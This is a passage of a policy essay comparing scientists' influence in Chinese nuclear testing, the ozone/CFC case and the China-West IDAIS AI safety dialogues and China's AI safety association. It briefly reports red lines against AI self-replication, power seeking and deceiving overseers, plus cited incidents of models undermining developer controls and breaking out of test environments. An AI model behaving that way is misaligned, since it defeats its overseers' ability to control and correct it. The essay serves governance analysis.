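| Leaders' uncertainty | No. They had decided to build a bomb. | Partly. The army and the foreign ministry gave them conflicting advice. |
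| State access | Yes, but officials used it mainly to give instructions. | Yes. Zhu dealt with the highest military body. |
| Technical monopoly | No. The bomb project had its own scientists. | Largely. The nuclear establishment had the only experts in both the technical and the strategic questions. |
| Policy window | No. A test ban would have blocked China's first tests. | Yes. China wanted to repair its reputation, and negotiations were under way. |
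| Authority over the builders | Yes. The state ran the bomb project. | Yes. The leadership could close the test site to the weapons scientists. |

The outcome in 1988–96 fits poorly with epistemic community theory. Chinese nuclear experts came closer to a technical monopoly than the scientists in any of the Soviet cases, yet the leadership rejected the weapons laboratories' advice to continue testing. The experts could tell the leaders how a ban would affect the arsenal, but the decision depended on how much a good reputation was worth, which technical knowledge could not settle.

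China's leaders also had less secure authority over the builders outside the test site. In 1991 and 1992 China promised to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports of longer-range missiles. Chinese companies went on helping Iran to make a shorter-range missile that the rules did not cover, and some of the equipment they reportedly supplied was also useful for longer-range ones. Gill and Medeiros report that when the foreign ministry objected to such deals, officials of Polytechnologies, an arms exporter then under the army's general staff, replied that earning money for China's modernisation took precedence over everything else. Export controls have since become more formal, but at the time even state-owned companies did not reliably keep to the promises China's leaders had made to Washington.

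## The ozone scientists and the chemical companies

Private companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and sold them for use in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics factories. In the nuclear cases, governments made the technology. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by that date. Haas's own study in the 1992 special issue is about this case, which is the theory's closest precedent for a dangerous technology built by companies.

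### What scientists knew in 1974, 1985 and 1987

CFCs were useful because they are not poisonous, do not burn and hardly react with anything. Their low reactivity also keeps them in the air for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere.

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide, which then loses the oxygen atom, leaving the chlorine free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground,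 where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

Scientists could not say how much ozone would be lost. Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 per cent loss, but a few years later it predicted only 2 to 4 per cent. The harm also depended on how fast emissions grew. According to Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), models projected 90 per cent more damage to public health if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year rather than 1.2 per cent. Over the hundred years the models covered, emissions would roughly triple at the lower rate and grow almost twelvefold at the higher one.

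In May 1985 British scientists reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. They still had not agreed on the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the best evidence came afterwards. Research aircraft soon detected chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic stratosphere, which was strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent.

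### Haas's account and Grundmann's objection

Haas interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has its headquarters. He concluded that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers affected the timing and strictness of CFC controls. Its members gathered information and took it to governments and manufacturers. They persuaded individuals and took control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Haas thinks their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation every other government and company faced.

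Lee Thomas, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in 1986 that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. EPA officials argued publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. That November the State Department set out American principles for a treaty. UNEP ran the negotiations, and in 1987 it brought scientists together to compare different models' predictions under different controls. Six months before the treaty was signed, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks thought a cut of 10 to 20 per cent was the most that countries could manage in the next decade.

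UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members that Haas identified. Besides Rowland, Molina and other scientists, they include Thomas, UNEP's director Mostafa Tolba and two senior State Department officials. This weakens Haas's claim somewhat, because if the head of the regulating agency belongs to the community, any rule the agency makes counts as the community's influence. It is harder to show whether the scientists changed what these officials wanted.

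The sociologist Reiner Grundmann doubts that an epistemic community existed in the early years. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002), he gives more credit to a few outspoken scientists, such as Rowland, and to the public alarm they helped raise. Many colleagues considered Rowland an extremist for demanding a ban on CFCs in spray cans. In the early 1980s, opponents of regulation emphasized the differences between six separate assessments of the science. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, then persuaded the researchers to write a single international report, published in 1986. Grundmann accepts that officials used such reports to justify controls, but doubts that the reports drove the decision.

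Grundmann is probably right that publicity mattered more than consensus in getting governments to act. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. But the joint assessment was also useful in dealing with industry, because the largest manufacturer's scientists relied on similar models when they reviewed the company's position.

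### How DuPont changed its position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company responded to Molina and Rowland by helping to pay for research and asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed 8 billion dollars a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

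The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict other uses. DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the proposal. The company had spent about 70 million dollars on research into possible substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It stopped funding this research after the National Academy lowered its estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

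By the mid-1980s, growing sales of CFCs for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the loss of the spray can market. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of what this growth would do to the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that production should not rise any further, and senior managers agreed.

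In September 1986, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions under a UN agreement. The company still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but accepted that emissions three to five times higher would do serious damage. At 2.5 per cent growth a year, emissions would triple in about 45 years. DuPont also said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

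This was support for a cap rather than a ban. DuPont later accepted the 50 per cent cut in the Montreal Protocol, partly because it expected American law to be stricter without a treaty. It still maintained that the science did not justify immediate reductions. In February 1988 three US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out production (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*).

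### Did profit or science move the company?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont mainly pursued its economic interest. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with low profit margins. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer competitors could enter the market, and companies expected to sell them for five to ten times the price. No customer would pay this while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

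Most customers could afford the switch to CFC substitutes. As a hypothetical example, if a 500-dollar refrigerator contained 2 dollars' worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add 18 dollars, or less than 4 per cent, to the price of the refrigerator.

Tolba, whom Haas counts as a member of the epistemic community, gave a similar explanation in 1990. He said the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could sell more profitable compounds in their place. Greenpeace quotes the remark in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

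The profit motive does not explain the timing well. DuPont had poor margins and knew of several substitutes by 1980, yet it opposed regulation and then gave up the research. It also could not be sure of a profit in 1986. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua 2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes, and concludes that the treaty prompted almost all of this innovation, contrary to the common belief that substitutes were ready beforehand. DuPont had candidate chemicals in 1986, but it still had to test them for toxicity and build factories to make them. Its gains were also smaller than it had hoped, because electronics firms switched to cleaning with water, Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs, and environmental groups won limits on some of the substitutes.

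Scientific evidence was not enough either. European producers could read the same studies, and Maxwell and Briscoe think they had the same long-term interest in substitutes. But they resisted controls for longer, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The American ban on spray cans had cost US producers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European governments had rejected a similar ban. American companies therefore had more reason to expect new rules at home and to want the same rules for their European rivals. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann likewise suggests that this wish for equal terms may explain why the American companies changed first.

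Expected regulation thus best explains why DuPont moved when it did, and the prospect of new sales made the change easier to accept. But regulators were threatening to act because of the ozone hole and the scientists' warnings. The objection therefore shows that the experts influenced DuPont largely through the government, not that they had no influence.

### Three routes from experts to a company

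Experts can influence a company through binding rules, through its own scientists, or through its customers and reputation. All three played some part in the ozone case.

The evidence is strongest for binding rules, which affected companies even before they came into force. In 1986 Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An environmental manager at an electronics firm later said it had switched away from CFCs early because "the writing was on the wall". The rules also had to cover competitors. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. Developing countries, where CFC use was growing quickly, wanted help with the costs, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund for them.

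The best evidence for the influence of company scientists comes from March 1988. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, so he knew its evidence firsthand. As soon as the panel reported, he and Steed advised that DuPont would have to all but eliminate CFC production, and senior managers agreed within a week. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

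Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical of this account, because DuPont's managers also knew that the findings would bring faster regulation, and the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. McFarland and Steed probably brought the decision forward, but it is less likely that they could have made DuPont abandon a product whose future still looked good. Maxwell and Briscoe describe no case in which the company's scientists prevailed against its commercial interest.

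Customers acted fastest, but only where changing was easy. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household-products company, announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed before any federal ban, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. Consumers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, but they could not choose the coolant in a refrigerator, and public interest faded once spray cans had changed. DuPont lost sales when these customers left, but it did not change its position on regulation. Concern for its reputation influenced how it announced the phase-out in 1988, when its vice-president for external affairs urged colleagues to act before a competitor took the credit.

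### What differs from AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for countries that might lose from the treaty. It adds that AI develops faster than environmental problems do, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

The consensus in 1987 was less complete than this suggests, but scientists could measure the harm, using instruments on the ground and in aircraft to record how much ozone was missing and which chemicals were present. Some harms from AI can also be measured, but the worst ones scientists warn of, such as losing control of a very capable system, have not happened. A sceptical company therefore has no comparable measurements to check.

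Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and a company that closed its factories ended its supply. Relatively few companies build the most capable AI models, but some publish their models' parameters, which other people can keep copying and running after the developer stops. CFC makers could also sell their customers another chemical that did the same job. AI companies have no equally clear replacement for a more capable model, and some safety measures would require them to delay its release or limit what it can do.

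Probably the most important difference between CFCs and AI is that no government expected to lose military power by making fewer CFCs, while many expect military and economic advantages from AI. Leaders who accept the AI scientists' warnings may therefore still be reluctant to restrain their own companies while rivals keep developing the technology.

### The six conditions in the ozone case

| Condition | Did it hold? | Grounds |
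|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Largely | University and government scientists agreed that chlorine could destroy ozone, but not on how much or on what had caused the Antarctic hole. |
| Leaders' uncertainty | Yes | Estimates of the damage had changed several times, and the hole surprised everyone. |
| State access | Yes | The heads of the EPA and UNEP supported controls, and scientists advised both bodies. |
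| Technical monopoly | No | DuPont had its own atmospheric scientists, and the companies knew most about substitutes. |
| Policy window | Yes | The ozone hole alarmed the public just as governments were beginning to negotiate under a 1985 UN convention. |
| Authority over the builders | Yes, in the main producing countries | Governments could regulate the companies by law, and the American spray can ban had shown that one of them would. |

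Atmospheric scientists lacked a monopoly on technical knowledge, and this could have stopped the treaty. They could say what CFCs did to ozone, but governments relied on the manufacturers to tell them how soon anyone could do without the chemicals. Falkner calls this "technological power" and notes that governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes. If DuPont had insisted that no substitute was possible, officials would have struggled to disprove it. Instead, DuPont publicly estimated that substitutes would take five years. This gave the EPA and environmental groups a strong argument for a complete phase-out within a decade, although DuPont itself wanted 20 to 30 years.

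## The joint AI safety statements signed by Chinese scientists

Since October 2023, Chinese and Western AI scientists have met five times to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have published a joint statement after each meeting. Four scientists started the series, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. The meetings are Track II diplomacy, because nobody negotiates for a government, but the scientists have sometimes presented their conclusions to officials afterwards.

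### What the signatories asked for

The ozone scientists wanted governments to restrict one family of chemicals. The AI scientists have asked for much more, and their demands have changed from one meeting to the next.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Developers would have to accept independent audits and convince regulators that their systems would not cross certain red lines. If a system did cross one,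 every copy would have to be shut down. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Four of the signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI).

The Oxford signatories did not define the red lines. The group did so in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). There are five, and the signatories expected to add more:

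1. *Autonomous replication or improvement.* An AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. *Power seeking.* It must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
3. *Assisting weapon development.* It must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
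4. *Cyberattacks.* It must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. *Deception.* It must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The ban on deception protects the other four bans, since a system that could hide its abilities would pass any test for them. Regulators would have to decide where the lines are, because the statement uses words such as "unduly" and "substantially". The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs as well as models. They also proposed that access to global markets should depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe. Thirteen of the 24 signatories were Chinese, including the chief executive of the AI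 company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed ways for governments to enforce such limits. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels reprinted the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Governments would set up an international body of national safety authorities and agree on warning thresholds below each red line. Models under the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of more capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the system's design makes harm improbable, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The signatories wanted safety cases because tests give only a rough understanding of what a model might do. They also proposed international funds for safety research, which would eventually amount to a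 third of spending on AI research and development. Eleven of the 31 people on the published list were Chinese.

The group met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the city's World AI Conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes as China's flagship AI event. This time the main subject was deception. The 32 signatories, 15 of them Chinese, argued that some systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and to agree on red lines that other countries could verify. They also called for research into systems safe by design.

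At the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the group turned to the risk of criminals and terrorists using AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also wanted developers to check the identities of people using the models most capable of cyberattacks, and to start removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

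The London signatories mentioned loss of control over AI only as a later danger. This change of subject probably makes it easier for governments to agree, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to be able to shut down hospitals. But a government could act on most of the London proposals without accepting that AI systems might escape control, the fear that prompted the series.

### Who signed and who did not

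Twenty-five Chinese people signed at least one of the four statements issued from 2023 to 2025. The count includes everyone whose main post was at an organisation in China, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The names and posts come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Main post | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
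|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| University, after running a technology company | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State-backed institute | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Company that trains frontier models | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Other company or organisation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Former diplomat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 25 |

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, has his own row in the table. He took part in the Venice meeting, and IDAIS elsewhere counts him as a signatory, but his name is missing from the published list. The state-backed institutes are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an academy under the industry ministry. Some of them also train large models, so they are not sharply distinct from the companies.

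The four company signatories are Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun, who each signed only one statement. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Tencent and no current employee of Baidu signed any of the four statements. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was also absent from the second round of a Chinese industry pledge on safety.

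The Western lists have a similar gap. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google did. The gap matters because in the ozone case a DuPont scientist sat on the expert panel and then advised his managers to give up CFCs. The dialogues could influence Zhipu in this way, since its chief executive and chief scientist have both signed, but they have no such link with DeepSeek.

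Some people met the group without signing. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing to officials and company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee, who is not among the signatories. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, but the only signatories from his laboratory are two of its researchers. People may decline to sign for many reasons, including an employer's caution, so these absences do not show that Lee or Zhou disagreed.

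### Do they form an epistemic community?

Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires members to share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy enterprise. The signatories clearly share a wish to avoid catastrophe and spread the benefits of AI, but this hardly sets them apart because almost everyone wants the same.

The signatories have become clearer over time about how AI might escape human control. In Oxford they wrote that future systems might do so, but did not explain how. The Beijing red lines imply that people would struggle to correct or switch off a system that could copy and improve itself, gain influence and mislead its overseers. In Shanghai they added examples of existing systems that had acted against their developers' controls.

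They may still disagree about the cause. Zeng Yi signed the first three statements, yet *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes him as saying that the biggest obstacle to coexistence between humans and AI lies in humans. Recent incidents are also open to more than one interpretation. In October 2026, after several organisations disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, Bengio and 419 other scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories noted that the incidents could be seen as failures to align the models' behaviour with their developers' intentions or as lapses in ordinary computer security, and they wanted work on both. An expert who blamed only poor security would accept the same facts but have little reason to fear that AI will escape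 control altogether.

The Beijing signatories accepted three ways for a developer to demonstrate safety: rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. Chinese researchers have also published measurements of the risk of AI agents copying themselves, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Experts in any country can repeat and dispute such measurements, as seismologists did with records of underground tests.

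Haas also expected a real epistemic community to give up its advice if the evidence turned against it, as he thought the whale biologists would. The IDAIS signatories have said what developers must prove, but not what finding would persuade them that loss of control is unlikely. Such a finding is hard to name, because the good behavior of today's systems may not show how more capable ones will behave. Their London forecast is easier to test, because by April 2027 it should be possible to tell whether small groups have gained the cyberattack capabilities that the signatories predicted.

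The signatories agree most clearly on policy. At every meeting they have called for governments to require some form of safety testing or audit, and at the first three they proposed spending a third of research budgets on safety. But Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to direct their professional work at the problem. Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, fits this description well, but Tian Suning, an investor who signed in Beijing, may not.

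The regular signatories nearly meet the definition. Yao signed all four statements up to 2025, and Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu and Xue Lan, a governance specialist at Tsinghua, each signed at least three. Fourteen of the 25 signed only one statement. The full list is closer to the kind of coalition Sebenius described, in which a few committed experts gather wider support for a policy.

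### Chinese experts with other priorities

The signatories do not represent Chinese AI experts in general. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* describes the experts who worry about threats to human existence as an influential minority. Chinese officials often mean something else by "safety"; the same review cites a technical standard for generative AI that lists among the main risks content that violates "core socialist values" or incites people to overthrow the state.

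Some Chinese experts accept that AI is dangerous but think other matters are more urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank recognised the risk of losing control over AI but gave it medium-to-low priority. That position is harder for the IDAIS scientists to answer than denial, because the disagreement is about how to divide attention and money. But an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank warned in 2025 that humans could lose control of AI, so the concern has spread beyond the scientists who attend the dialogues.

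The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism about AI among Chinese policymakers and the public. No good poll of Chinese AI researchers is available. The closest substitute is a survey of students at the country's two leading universities, some of whom will become researchers or officials. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

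People can expect AI to be good on balance and still think that a small chance of disaster deserves precautions. In another version of their article, also titled *Survey*, 60.7 per cent of the students thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. They worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk. The Oxford, Beijing and London signatories did not mention state surveillance. Mentioning it would have been awkward for Chinese participants, and perhaps for some Western ones, so the subjects of a joint statement may reflect what people can safely sign as well as what worries them most.

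### The comparison with Pugwash

The IDAIS participants wrote in Beijing that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent nuclear war, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, explicitly compared IDAIS to Pugwash, presenting it as a similar response to a similar danger. He credited Pugwash with influencing the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

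The evidence for that record is moderately strong for the ABM Treaty and much weaker for the partial test ban. Gardels also argued that only "disinterested" scientists who know the technology from the inside can restrain ambitious companies and governments. Several signatories run or advise AI companies, so they have inside knowledge but are less disinterested.

Fynn Heide, one of the organisers, who went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, co-wrote a report that makes a more careful case, published at about the same time as the Oxford statement. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) cites research suggesting that epistemic communities helped with nuclear arms control, and recommends similar meetings for AI. It also argues that American and Chinese developers might both neglect safety because each expects the other to do so. If scientists from both countries publicly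 say that they are worried, each side has some reason to think that the other will match its precautions.

Joint statements could work even if nobody at the meeting changes their mind, as long as developers believe the signatories and expect them to affect what rival companies do. But an American competitor of DeepSeek learns little about DeepSeek's plans from a statement signed by professors at Tsinghua.

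Guest and colleagues also expected the Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and warned that this might limit what the Chinese participants could say. They compared the Chinese participants with the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. The comparison is fair, but Millionshchikov and Velikhov were also useful because of their close ties to the state.

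Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete. It adds that much depends on whether their findings reach policymakers, who may also co-opt experts or blame them. Lawfare is more sceptical about China, arguing that Chinese experts may advise within permitted limits but do not put independent pressure on the state. This would be a serious weakness in an American lobby, but it matters less for an epistemic community in a centralised country, where the Soviet cases suggest that persuading a few leaders can be enough.

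There is little published evidence of influence on those leaders. The organisers reported that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the red lines in 2024, but did not name the officials or any decision that followed. The officials may only have been polite, since the statement did not commit them to anything.

### How often they meet

The IDAIS meetings are about as frequent as the main Pugwash conferences. The five so far took place over 30 months, five to ten months apart. The four since Oxford lasted about 12 days in total, while the first joint session of Paul Doty's Soviet-American group, in June 1964, lasted two weeks alone. The same people in Doty's group kept returning to missile defence in later sessions. IDAIS has instead covered red lines, enforcement, deception and misuse in turn.

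Participants also meet outside the dialogues. Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who signed in Shanghai, co-led a World Internet Conference report on managing AI risks. In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together for a second time to set priorities for the field (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)). Hu Naying, another Shanghai signatory, took part. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have attended all five dialogues, the kind of repeated contact that Cross considers important.

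Unlike IDAIS, the 1960s meetings included sceptics. The Americans had to win Millionshchikov over, and Shchukin was still arguing against them in 1967. IDAIS began with Chinese scientists who already shared the concern, since Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to found it, and Guest and colleagues advised organisers to choose people keen to improve safety. Such a group can agree on a text in two or three days. But its agreement is weak evidence that its arguments would convince a Chinese engineer who thinks loss of control is science fiction, and there is no published account of the dialogues changing a Chinese participant's mind.

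That engineer's employer may matter more than the engineer. Officials and company heads most need convincing, and the scientists met them after the Beijing and Shanghai sessions. A single presentation is much weaker contact than the years of argument the Soviet scientists had, so any lasting persuasion would have to come from the Chinese signatories after the foreign participants had gone home.

### What a signature shows

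A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a text, but not how strongly they believe it or which parts they believe. Joint statements involve compromise, so a signatory who cares mainly about bioweapons may accept a paragraph on power-seeking machines to get the rest.

The versions in different languages also sometimes differ. The English text of the Oxford statement says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text says that it will. The English version of the London statement says trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences are probably translation errors, but the Oxford one counts against the suspicion that Chinese scientists sign strong warnings in English and soften them for readers at home.

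What the signatories tell Chinese audiences is better evidence of their sincerity. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings by prominent researchers, including Huang Tiejun of BAAI, mostly from Chinese-language platforms and speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. A scientist who only wanted to please Western colleagues would have little reason to repeat the warning there. Zeng also signed the two best-known international appeals of 2023, one for a pause in training the most powerful models and one on the risk of extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, so its collection looks for encouraging quotations.

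Some of the demands would also disadvantage China. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the London signatories, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, especially wanted developers to delay dangerous open-weight releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. By the test used for Pugwash, a conclusion that one's own side would find inconvenient is a good sign of independent judgement. This evidence is not conclusive, since the Chinese government may have its own reasons to want tighter control over what companies publish, and no IDAIS statement criticises a Chinese policy by name.

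The regular Chinese signatories probably mean what they signed. The evidence for this is their domestic warnings, their persistence and the content of the London text. The evidence is weaker for those who signed once, and weakest for the company staff among them. Zhang Peng's signature does not bind Zhipu to spend a third of its research budget on safety. A scientist can also sincerely want limits on AI while working for an organisation that is trying to build it faster.

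## China's AI safety association and scientists' access to the state

Scientists who sincerely want limits on AI still have to reach the officials who could impose them. The Soviet scientists Mikhail Millionshchikov and Yevgeny Velikhov could take an argument to the party leadership. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest test of whether Chinese AI scientists can do the same. Several regular IDAIS signatories helped found it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies in Britain, the United States and elsewhere that study the dangers of advanced AI.

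### How the association came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the British summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to reconstruct how Chinese experts then worked to create one of their own. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July the Communist Party's leaders, at a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". They did not specify the risks, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

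Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later headed a separate institute for the city of Beijing. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name, adopted five months later, literally means the same thing, so the plan was probably well advanced by September.

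In the end the government did not have to choose a winner, because the association is a coalition of existing institutions. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, lists eight founders:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- four research institutes: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
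- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

The last of these had little record in AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development. They name Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying as notable in building the association. Tsinghua, where three of them work, also provides the association's address and telephone number.

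It is less clear which ministry backs the association. Fu wrote at the launch that it had government support but did not say from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues thought the most likely sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which had recently taken a larger role in AI policy. An official of that agency later confirmed publicly that the government backs the association, according to AI Frontiers. Nobody has published a document showing which department supervises the association or reads its advice.

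The association was launched in Paris at a side event of an international AI summit. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an eyewitness account, describes the official Chinese delegation under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as low-key and the new association as one of the main points of interest on the Chinese side. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes the timing to China's absence from the international network of safety institutes, which China could ask to join once it had a body of its own.

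### What the association has and has not done

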